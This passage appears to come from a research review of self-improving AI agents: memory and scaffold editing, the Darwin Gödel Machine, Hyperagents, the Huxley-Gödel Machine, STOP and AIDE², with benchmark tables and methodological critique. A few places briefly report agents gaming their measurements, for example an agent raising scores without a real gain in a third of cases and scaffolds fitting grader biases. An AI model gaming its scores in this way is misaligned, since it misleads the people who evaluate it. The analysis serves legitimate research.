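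### Attribution, retrieval and pruning

To learn a useful lesson from a failure, an agent needs to know what caused it, and it often can't tell that from the score. Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks, chosen because agents frequently failed them, and found problems in the benchmark itself in all 74. Only 35 also had a supported fault on the agent's side. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these figures can't be used to estimate the benchmark's overall defect rate. But an agent that drew a lesson from each of the other 39 failures would have been correcting mistakes that the audit could not confirm it had made.

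Ye and colleagues give an example of such a lesson. An agent on a shopping site was asked for something to relieve jaw clenching. The intended answer was a mouth guard, but the agent recommended seeing a dentist. It learned from this failure to gather more details about the patient before giving medical guidance, which would help in a clinic but not with shopping.

A scaffold should be able to retrieve nothing when even the nearest stored entries don't fit the task, because poorly matched entries can mislead the agent. *LifeMem* (2026) describes how another memory method, Synapse, failed on a fact-checking task unlike anything it had stored. Synapse retrieved records of API calls, whose available actions were quite different, and these misled the agent. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that poorly matched experience can make agents worse at new tasks, and that learning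 from their own failures did not work consistently across environments.

Pruning needs evidence about which entries have stopped helping. ACE's counters provide some, but they record the model's own opinion of each bullet. An agent that passes a map task with the haversine formula would probably mark the bullet recommending that formula as helpful. Removing duplicates wouldn't remove that bullet either, or an entry that was correct until an interface changed.

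*SoK* (2026), a review of the field, identifies verifying skills before they are added as the main obstacle for skills. It recommends testing new skills on held-out tasks, as software teams test new code. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, lists several systems that already do this, but notes that systems storing past episodes mostly filter them for relevance instead. Those episodes can influence the agent without passing any quality test.

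### Why reading the entries isn't enough

A reviewer reading a playbook would quickly spot advice to use an API in a browser-only environment. The haversine entry is harder to judge because the formula is correct and a straight-line estimate is sometimes good enough. The entry causes harm when the agent retrieves it even though the site could have supplied the actual route.

Entries also interact, so two that are reasonable separately can conflict. One might instruct the bug-fixing agent to run the full test suite before submitting a patch, and another to stop any command after ten minutes. In a project whose tests take an hour, an agent that follows both can never submit. A scaffold that retrieves three entries at a time can form 7,770 combinations from a store of 37, and nearly 940,000 from a store of 179. Most of these combinations will never occur, but too many might occur for anyone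 to test them all.

Matched runs with and without a memory entry can measure its effect, but only on the chosen tasks and with the other entries stored at the time. An entry may start doing harm later even if no one edits it, because adding another entry can change what the scaffold retrieves, and a change in the project can make a tested lesson false.

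## Changing tools, workflows and the agent's own code

A stored lesson affects an agent only if the scaffold retrieves it and the model follows it, but a change to the scaffold's code takes effect whenever that code runs. Suppose the bug-fixing agent often submits patches without running the tests. A memory entry could remind it to run them, while new control code could block every submission until the tests have run. The agent could also gain a tool that finds every call to a given function, or a workflow in which it writes three patches and picks the best one.

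Some systems use a fixed "meta-agent" to write and revise other agents. A coding agent can revise itself, because its own scaffold is also code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof with tests on coding benchmarks. Their search begins with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. It builds an archive of working versions by repeating four steps:

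1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few working children.
2. Diagnose a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the benchmark's official tests. It proposes one general improvement and describes it in the form of a software issue.
3. Edit the code. The parent implements the proposal in its own codebase, which produces a child.
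4. Test the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest children get a further 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The probability of choosing a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. A version that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker version next. This gives the search a way out of dead ends. In the SWE-bench run, the line of versions leading to the best agent twice included a child that scored below its parent.

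An edit can make the agent better at editing, but the model's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping versions in the archive all stay fixed.

### Scores and costs in 2025

Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search used only 50 of the Polyglot tasks, and the score on those rose more, by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%.

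Some edits gave the agent better tools, such as one for replacing a specific string instead of overwriting a whole file. Others changed the workflow so the agent made several attempts and used another model call to choose among them. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more computation on each task.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
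|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edit the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The search made almost no progress without the archive. When the original agent made every edit, the search still achieved 19 points of the full method's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not require an editor that improves. There is some evidence that the editor did improve, though, since 51.3% of the children in the full method could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote them.

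The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. The comparison therefore used equal numbers of iterations but unequal budgets, and the cheaper runs might have closed some of the gap with about $12,000 more each.

The gains transferred to other models on SWE-bench but barely on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. On Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.8% with the scaffold evolved using o3-mini and 35.6% with the original. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot result hardly supports this. Transfer between benchmarks was better. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original's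 14.2%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and researchers have since found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Memorisation alone can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, because the original and evolved agents used the same model. But if a test wrongly rejects a patch, the diagnosis step may look for a fault that the agent doesn't have. METR's maintainer reviews also showed that a patch can pass the tests and still not be acceptable to merge.

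### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar system, SICA, developed at about the same time. SICA is meant to become cheaper and faster as well as perform better on benchmarks.

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine differ mainly in how they search. SICA builds on the best version found so far, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can return to any version in its archive. Zhang and colleagues intended the "always edit the best version" row in the table as a stand-in for SICA. The lower scores in that row suggest that the broader search works better, but they come from a reconstruction inside the Darwin Gödel Machine rather than SICA itself.

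The version of an agent with the best score may still produce poor descendants when it modifies itself. Niu and colleagues point to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the quality of its descendants.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

An evolved agent may do better partly because it makes more attempts, in which case the original agent might do as well if given the same number. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected set of 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

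Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. Parallel sampling made five independent attempts with the original scaffold, and sequential refinement revised the previous attempt each time. "Harness evolution" tried successive versions of one scaffold shared by all tasks, with one attempt per task for each version. "Harness scaling" instead rewrote the scaffold separately for each task. These are averages over the three models:

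| Method | No tests available | Tests available, solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting the scaffold did not beat the best simple method in either condition. With tests available, harness evolution reached a 79.0% success rate, mostly because it had five attempts. A single attempt with the evolved scaffold succeeded 69.7% of the time, about two points more than with the original.

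This comparison arguably leaves out the main benefit of a better scaffold, which is that later tasks can reuse it. Extra sampling uses more compute on every task and works best with a test that identifies the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution, which is good evidence against a large benefit from reuse, but not against a small one. With two runs of 34 tasks per model, one extra success changes a model's score by about 1.5 points. They also tested only one evolution method, AHE, and disabled the part of it that looks up existing scaffolds.

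A stronger reply is that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a scaffold to improve, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. Wang and colleagues made this point themselves and went on to test agents on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar visual games, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. On the 25 public games, letting the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, within the same limit of 2,000 actions. Letting it rewrite only its memory raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive frames.

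Gains over 12 hours were smaller on five games and simulators from another benchmark, EdgeBench, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. In both experiments, the agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time. The results are good evidence that writing its own tools helps an agent work through a long, unfamiliar task, but they don't show that those tools would help with another task.

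### Restraining the search

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to make scaffold changes carry over to new tasks. Its method borrows from regularisation, the machine-learning practice of limiting how closely a model fits its training data. The agent can edit any part of the scaffold, but the search limits how edits are proposed and accepted.

RRSI caps how many separate edits each proposed candidate can contain and lowers the cap over time, so early candidates can combine several changes, while later ones contain few enough that it's clear which edit made the difference. The search also records rejected ideas and, when progress stalls, reserves some edits for parts of the scaffold it hasn't tried changing.

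On the acceptance side, a model first reads each candidate's code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. The remaining candidates must score no more than δ below the best score so far, where δ is the variation that Xia and colleagues measured by running the unchanged scaffold repeatedly. If a candidate's gain exceeds δ, it must also justify its cost:

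ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

Here ΔS is the gain in score, ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, and β₀ and β₁ are constants that set how large a token increase a given gain can justify. Finally, the search marks for deletion any components that have stopped producing gains.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 evolved a scaffold on 120 legal tasks. Xia and colleagues then tested it on three other workplace benchmarks:

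| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Average on the three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved without restraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Evolved with RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestrained search did better on the tasks used in the search and gained almost nothing on others. Of the four earlier methods that Xia and colleagues tested, two scored below the original scaffold on the other benchmarks. Language models grade some of these workplace tasks, so a scaffold might score well by producing text that fits the grader's biases. But RRSI also gained 4.3 points on an unseen engineering benchmark graded by simulators and other fixed tests.

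In coding, the transfer was smaller. A scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench gained 6.0 points there, but only raised SWE-bench Verified from 82.0% to 83.8%.

RRSI is a good answer to the objection that evolved scaffolds do not generalise, but only a partial answer to the objection about budgets. In the workplace experiment, its scaffold used 55% more tokens than the original, and Xia and colleagues did not test how well the original would do if it were given the extra tokens for more attempts.

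### When training the weights adds more

A scaffold can stop an agent from getting stuck, but the model still has to produce good work. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured these two effects separately on DeepPlanning, a set of travel-planning tasks. An undelivered plan scores zero, so the average score S is the share of tasks with a delivered plan, r, times the average quality of those plans, q:

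S = r × q

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, started with r = 0.59 and q = 0.266, which gives a score of about 0.16. A scaffold that only made the model deliver every plan could not raise the score above 0.266.

Tian and colleagues used a larger model, Kimi K3, to propose scaffold edits over 13 rounds for this model and 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. For the smaller model, delivery rose to 88%, and the share of runs that failed because the agent repeated itself or nearly exhausted its steps fell from 64% to 37%. The share that failed because a delivered plan was poor rose from 10% to 28%. This is partly because "poor plan" is essentially the label for failed runs with no other fault, so a run that would once have failed by looping gets this label if the agent now finishes a bad plan.

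They then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on successful runs with the evolved scaffold. These are scores on 72 tasks that neither method had used:

| Configuration | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold and weights | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Evolved scaffold only | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Trained weights only | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Combining the two changes helped the smaller model more than either did alone, but either was enough for the larger one. The larger model already delivered nearly all its plans, and training with the original scaffold reduced its poor plans from 28% of runs to 5%, which the scaffold search had not done. A control adapter trained on shuffled outputs made the model much worse, so the content of the successful runs mattered.

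Based on this, Tian and colleagues propose a simple rule: change the scaffold if an agent often loops or runs out of steps, and train the weights if it finishes but its work is poor. Scaffold changes also brought no measurable gain for three models whose delivered plans were very poor to begin with. The rule is plausible, but "ceiling" is too strong for what they found. They attribute the limit to this particular loop, in which the proposing model never saw a breakdown of what was wrong with the plans. They also used small models for the main experiments and did not compare the search with extra attempts.

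Training can't replace every scaffold change. On web-browsing tasks, the largest gain came from showing the model the two most recent pages instead of only the latest one. Adapters trained on runs with two pages did not reproduce the gain when the model saw only one, and gave no measurable further improvement when it saw both.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of change in one loop. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose whether to edit the scaffold around another model, gpt-oss-120b, or to train that model's weights. On LawBench, where the task is to assign Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges, scaffold edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% before progress stalled. Weight updates then raised it to 70.1%. The abstract of *SIA-W*, another version of this work, gives the gain from adding weight updates as 16 points instead of 20. It also reports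 that, compared with scaffold changes alone, adding weight updates cut the running time of a GPU program by 19% and improved performance on a biological data task by 19%.

The LawBench result is weak evidence that the model learned more law. By that stage, the agent was writing scripts that trained a conventional text classifier, and the weight updates favored scripts that classified cases more accurately. The training runs also used the test cases to calculate the reward, so 70.1% is not a score on unseen cases.

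### Coding skill, a sandbox, tests and write access

The model that writes the edits must be good at programming. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half the child agents lost the basic ability to edit code. The agent's own model need not be good at programming if a stronger model writes the edits, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments, but the result may then be self-modification only if the stronger model counts as part of the system.

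A new version can contain new faults, so it needs to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage other systems. Zhang and colleagues also set time limits and told the diagnosing model not to propose a certain kind of endless loop.

The search also needs automatic tests to compare many versions. When Wang and colleagues removed the tests and let the agent rely on its own judgement, harness evolution lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

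Finally, the editor needs write access to the scaffold, and the limits of that access affect what it can improve. In Tian and colleagues' loop, the editor could change prompts, settings, tools and the code between the model and its tools, but not the list of measurements it received. It therefore could not remove an unfavourable measurement, but it also could not add one that might have revealed why its plans were poor.

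### Why readable code is still hard to judge

Reading a code change before running it can reveal an obvious bug or a hard-coded answer, but *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this does not show how capable the changed agent will be.

One reason is that edits interact. Tian and colleagues removed parts of the 9B model's evolved scaffold to measure what each contributed. A ledger that tracked the state of the plan made no measurable difference by itself, so a reviewer who tested it alone would have rejected it. Combined with a file of lessons from earlier runs, it raised the score on unseen tasks by 0.092.

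The choice of tasks can also hide an effect. For the 4B model, removing a check that runs before the agent submits its plan did not hurt performance on the development tasks, but on unseen tasks it lowered the score by 0.077, and delivery fell from 88% to 73%.

An edit can also be clear and correct for the benchmark but wrong for other work. One of the changes that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent makes the scaffold discard any patch that is empty or modifies only test files and start the agent again, up to three attempts in total. This makes sense on SWE-bench, where the agent has to fix the source code. But if a developer asked the same agent to add missing tests, the scaffold would discard its first two attempts even if they were correct.

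More tasks of the same kind would not expose this fault. Zhang and colleagues used 200 SWE-bench tasks from only three projects. About three quarters of the tasks came from the web framework Django, and all were requests to change how the software works. A reviewer reading the code could find the problem, but only by thinking of a request that the benchmark doesn't contain.

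## Changing the update procedure itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code, but a fixed routine sets the aim of each edit. An agent that could rewrite such a routine would change its update procedure, which researchers often call the "improver". When the bug-fixing agent changes how it diagnoses failed repairs, the change fixes no bugs by itself. It is an improvement only if the agent's later edits are better than those the old routine would have produced.

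### STOP: a program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried this with a very small program. An improver I takes a scoring function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first version, the "seed improver", asks the model for several better versions of s, scores them and returns the best. The seed improver is itself a program, so it can also be the starting solution. It then needs a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average result that an improver achieves on a set of n ordinary tasks:

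û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code and this scoring function, and its output becomes the next improver: Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The main task was to write a program that predicts labels for strings of ten bits. Each label records whether a hidden subset of the bits adds up to an odd number, and some of the labels are wrong. The average score on new instances rose over the first rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. An improver that gets worse in one round also does the editing in the next, so the loop can help only if the model is good enough at the start.

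GPT-4 mostly proposed known search techniques, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One of its improvers kept the three best solutions and alternated between refining them and trying something new. Zelikman and colleagues took a successful improver from the bit-string task and applied it, unchanged, to five other problems:

| Problem | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
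|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Both improvers started from the same solution, so the better results come from the improver. But this improver was one of the better ones, so the table shows the results of a good run rather than a typical one. Zelikman and colleagues state that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

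### Hyperagents: one program that works and edits

STOP's improver only improves programs. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a single program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of versions, and it chooses parents in the same way.

The design responds to an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. In that paper, Zhang and colleagues argued that a higher coding score also shows a greater capacity for self-improvement, because an agent modifies itself by editing code. *Hyperagents* points out that this fails outside programming, since learning to write better poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

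The initial program was deliberately simple. Its task agent made one model call. Its meta agent received the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and had tools for running commands and editing files. One experiment covered two kinds of task in the same run. In the first, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The agent practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible. These are median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds:

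| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full Hyperagents system clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent. Its lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but its rewards almost always made the robot jump, while those from the customised system often only made it stand tall.

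The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the correct format would have been right about half the time. An existing AI reviewer designed by people scored 0.630, a much more informative baseline for the 0.710.

In coding, making the improver editable brought no clear advantage. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. This fits the original assumption, since coding is the one area where getting better at the task also makes an agent better at editing its own code.

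### What the meta agent learned, and whether it transfers

Some of the edits changed how the system improves. One hyperagent wrote a performance tracker that compares recent versions with older ones. Another edit added a memory of conclusions and plans. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next step was to combine them. According to a later entry, a correction had gone too far and the agent was now accepting 94% of papers.

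Neither a tracker nor a memory is specific to reviewing papers, so they might help with other work. To test this, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed, let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and measured the gain in test score from the starting task agent to the best new one. They also moved each part separately:

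| Task agent | Meta agent | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 |
| Transferred | Initial | 0.100 |
| Initial | Transferred | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that its changes were useful beyond the tasks that produced them. However, the starting point again makes the result look better than it is. The initial task agent scored zero because it did not produce grades in the required format, so a meta agent that reliably repairs output formats would already have a large advantage.

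The advantage was much smaller in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could also keep changing, the system scored 0.640 when it started from a transferred hyperagent and 0.610 when it started from the initial one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agent seems to have provided a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the final level. The system had less room to improve when it started from ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, and it raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%.

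The model's weights, the set of tasks and the evaluation were fixed in these experiments, and the hyperagent could change the rule for choosing parents only in a preliminary trial. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim that the system improved its ability to improve, but do not claim that improvement accelerated.

### When the weaker agent is the better parent

A search that can edit its improver needs a way to tell which versions are good at improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a similar coding system that builds on its best version so far, favour agents with high benchmark scores. These scores measure how well an agent currently repairs software, but not whether its code is easy to extend or whether its edits tend to break something.

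Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, proposed judging an agent by its family instead. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score one should expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over the final clade of a

U is an agent's score on the tasks, and the expectation is over the ways the search could go. This form assumes the search can identify its best agent at the end. Nobody can observe CMP during the search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests run so far. It divides the total number of passes in the clade by the total number of tests.

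Suppose two versions of the bug-fixing agent each have two children, and every agent has attempted 20 bugs:

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 12 | 11 | 10 | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Family B | 9 | 13 | 14 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

A search guided by the parents' own scores would edit A next, because A repairs 60% of the bugs and B only 45%. The clade estimate favours B, because A's children are worse than A, while B's are better than B and better than anything in family A.

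The estimate is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best descendant, so failed children can lower a promising family's score. If B had a third child that failed 20 out of 20 bugs, its clade would fall to 36 of 80, or 45%, although its best descendant would be as good as before. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often than others. If it stopped testing the third child after five failures, the clade would stand at 36 of 65, or 55.4%, still just ahead of A. It also picks parents partly at random, with more randomness when it has few test results, so an untested family can still be chosen.

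Wang and colleagues checked how well each measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, 0.444 for SICA's and 0.778 for the clade estimate. To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the clade estimate. These correlations give more weight to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlation was 0.512 against 0.444 for SICA's measure, a much smaller advantage, although on Polyglot the advantage remained large. An agent's own score therefore predicts its descendants' performance only weakly, but how much better the clade estimate does depends on whether the correlations are weighted.

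The effect on the final agents was modest. From a starting score of 40% on the 60 tasks, the best agent reached 56.7% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 53.3% with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. The saving in processor time was clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed 517 hours, compared with 1,231 for the older Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel.

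CMP is a good basis for deciding which agent to edit next, but it doesn't isolate editing skill. An agent's children might do better because the agent is a skilled editor, or because its code had one obvious fault that any editor would have fixed. CMP also depends on the search rule and the remaining budget, so the same agent can have a different value in a different search.

### Old and new improver, same starting agent

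In most self-improving systems, the agent and its improver change together, so the old improver works only on early agents and the new one only on later agents. Their gains are therefore not comparable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, illustrate this with two agents that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's. If a run applies its old improver to the first agent and its new one to the second, the new improver will look better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good.

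The error can also go the other way. Chen and colleagues cite ECG-RSI, a system that revises its own data pipeline, whose gains on outside benchmarks shrank over three rounds from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. Its improver might have stopped being useful, or it might equally be that the easy gains were gone and even a better improver could not have found more. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither could scores from a longer run of the same kind.

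The decisive experiment breaks the link between agent and improver. An experimenter makes identical copies of one starting agent, gives some to the old improver and some to the new one, allows both the same budget, and tests the resulting agents on tasks that neither improver has used. If g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on starting agent s, the new improver is better at s when

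g(s, I_new) > g(s, I_old)

The copies must match in everything, including memory files and saved code, except the improver, because two agents with the same score may still differ in how easy they are to improve.

A more common experiment compares a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed, as in the Hyperagents table. This measures whether keeping the improver editable helps over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different agents, so the comparison does not show that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same agent.

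Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver:

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, matched budget | 4 |
| Same starting point, budget not stated as matched | 3 |
| Changing versus fixed improver | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 23 studies with any comparison, 22 favoured the new process, but only four used the decisive design. Of these four, STOP had mixed results that depended on the model. MetaRSI gave one copy of a system to its original improver, which added 4.9 points, and another to its updated improver, which added 7.2. Sivia's results also favoured its learned improver. MASS relied mainly on grades from language models, and its results were flat on two benchmarks that test answers by running code. These four studies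 provide limited and uneven evidence for the central claim of recursive self-improvement, but they are not evidence against it.

The count needs some caution because the search found only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and two coders disagreed about how to classify 19% of the comparisons before they settled the differences. A paper's classification can also change when the paper is revised. Chen and colleagues did not count Hyperagents because its transfer test moved the task agent and the meta agent together. The Hyperagents version dated 3 November 2026, after the audit's cut-off, includes the separate transfers described above. The row with the initial task agent and the transferred meta agent has the form of a same-start comparison, even if its starting agent was unusually easy to improve.

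### AIDE²: a tie between two improvers

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on more demanding work. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it earns a higher average score on data that the research agent never sees.

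Over eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals. The system accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's production agent, which the company had developed by hand over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the search had not covered.

The accepted edits changed how the research agent searched. The original always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final version kept several strategies going and tried its best solution under a different strategy every five steps. It also summarised its history, which made its prompts about a fiftieth as long on two of the benchmarks. On a separate set of programming tasks, the agent raised its measured score without a matching real gain in 32% of cases, down from 55%.

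The number of accepted edits is weaker evidence than the outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues use a simple model in which a loop would accept about four of 99 worthless proposals by luck. The main run accepted seven, but two repeat runs accepted two and four. One accepted edit fixed a scoring script that had failed completely whenever a single test case failed, so part of the higher score may reflect better measurement rather than better research.

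Weco's production agent did all the rewriting during the eight days and did not itself change, so the main run improved a research agent but not the agent editing it. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added an "ignition test" using AIDE₄₇, the best version from the first 50 steps. In one arm, AIDE₄₇ edited a copy of itself, and in the other, Weco's agent edited an identical copy. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

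The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as editor and 0.782 with Weco's agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other arm, but the runs varied too much for this to mean much. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which was nearly unavoidable with three runs per arm. Even if every run with one editor had beaten every run with the other, there would have been a one in ten chance of such a split between equally good editors, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three put the three highest in one group. With four runs per arm, the chance would be about 3%.

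The test also leaves open whether AIDE₄₇ is a better editor than the agent it evolved from, because that earlier agent never served as the editor. It does show that an agent produced by the loop could replace a strong human-designed editor without an obvious loss. The final scores come from the same benchmark that guided the search. Both arms may also have been approaching its maximum score, which would make a real difference between the editors hard to see.

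### Drawing the boundary around a laboratory

The discussion so far has covered programs that edit programs. If a whole AI laboratory is treated as the system, the improver consists of the researchers, their AI tools, the training code and the computers, and the successor is the laboratory's next model. By this definition, a laboratory modifies its own update procedure whenever it uses one model to help build the next, although none of its models modifies its own.

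Under the wider boundary, the improver in AIDE² includes human work. The research agent began as a simplified version of an earlier human design, and the production agent, which people had spent two years on, did the editing. People also chose the tasks, scores and budgets. Comparing AIDE²'s eight days with those two years is therefore misleading. The production agent also had to work with existing products for customers, while the evolved agent only had to score well. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the evolved agent's complexity could make it harder to deploy. At least one of its rules never changed a decision in replays of the runs.

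Measuring a laboratory by how much of its research AI does can also mislead. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. If each step has to wait for the previous one, overall research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does a quarter of the work ten times faster, the overall pace increases by a factor of 1.29. Even if that quarter took no time, the factor would only be 1.33. To double the pace, AI has to take over more than half of the work, measured by the time it used to take, unless it also speeds up the rest. This is only a rough guide because real projects run in parallel, but it explains how AI could do a large share of the research while the next model arrives only slightly sooner.

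The work itself may also get harder. Srikanth and colleagues start from the observation that research needs increasing effort to sustain the same progress. A laboratory whose improver keeps getting better might therefore still release better models only at a constant rate. To an outsider, it would look much like a laboratory whose improver had not changed.

A laboratory's internal measurements can fail in the same way as a small system's. According to Chen and colleagues, A-Evolve-Training included a public leaderboard in its loop. The metric that guided development reached record highs, but the outside target did not improve. The developers do not present the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

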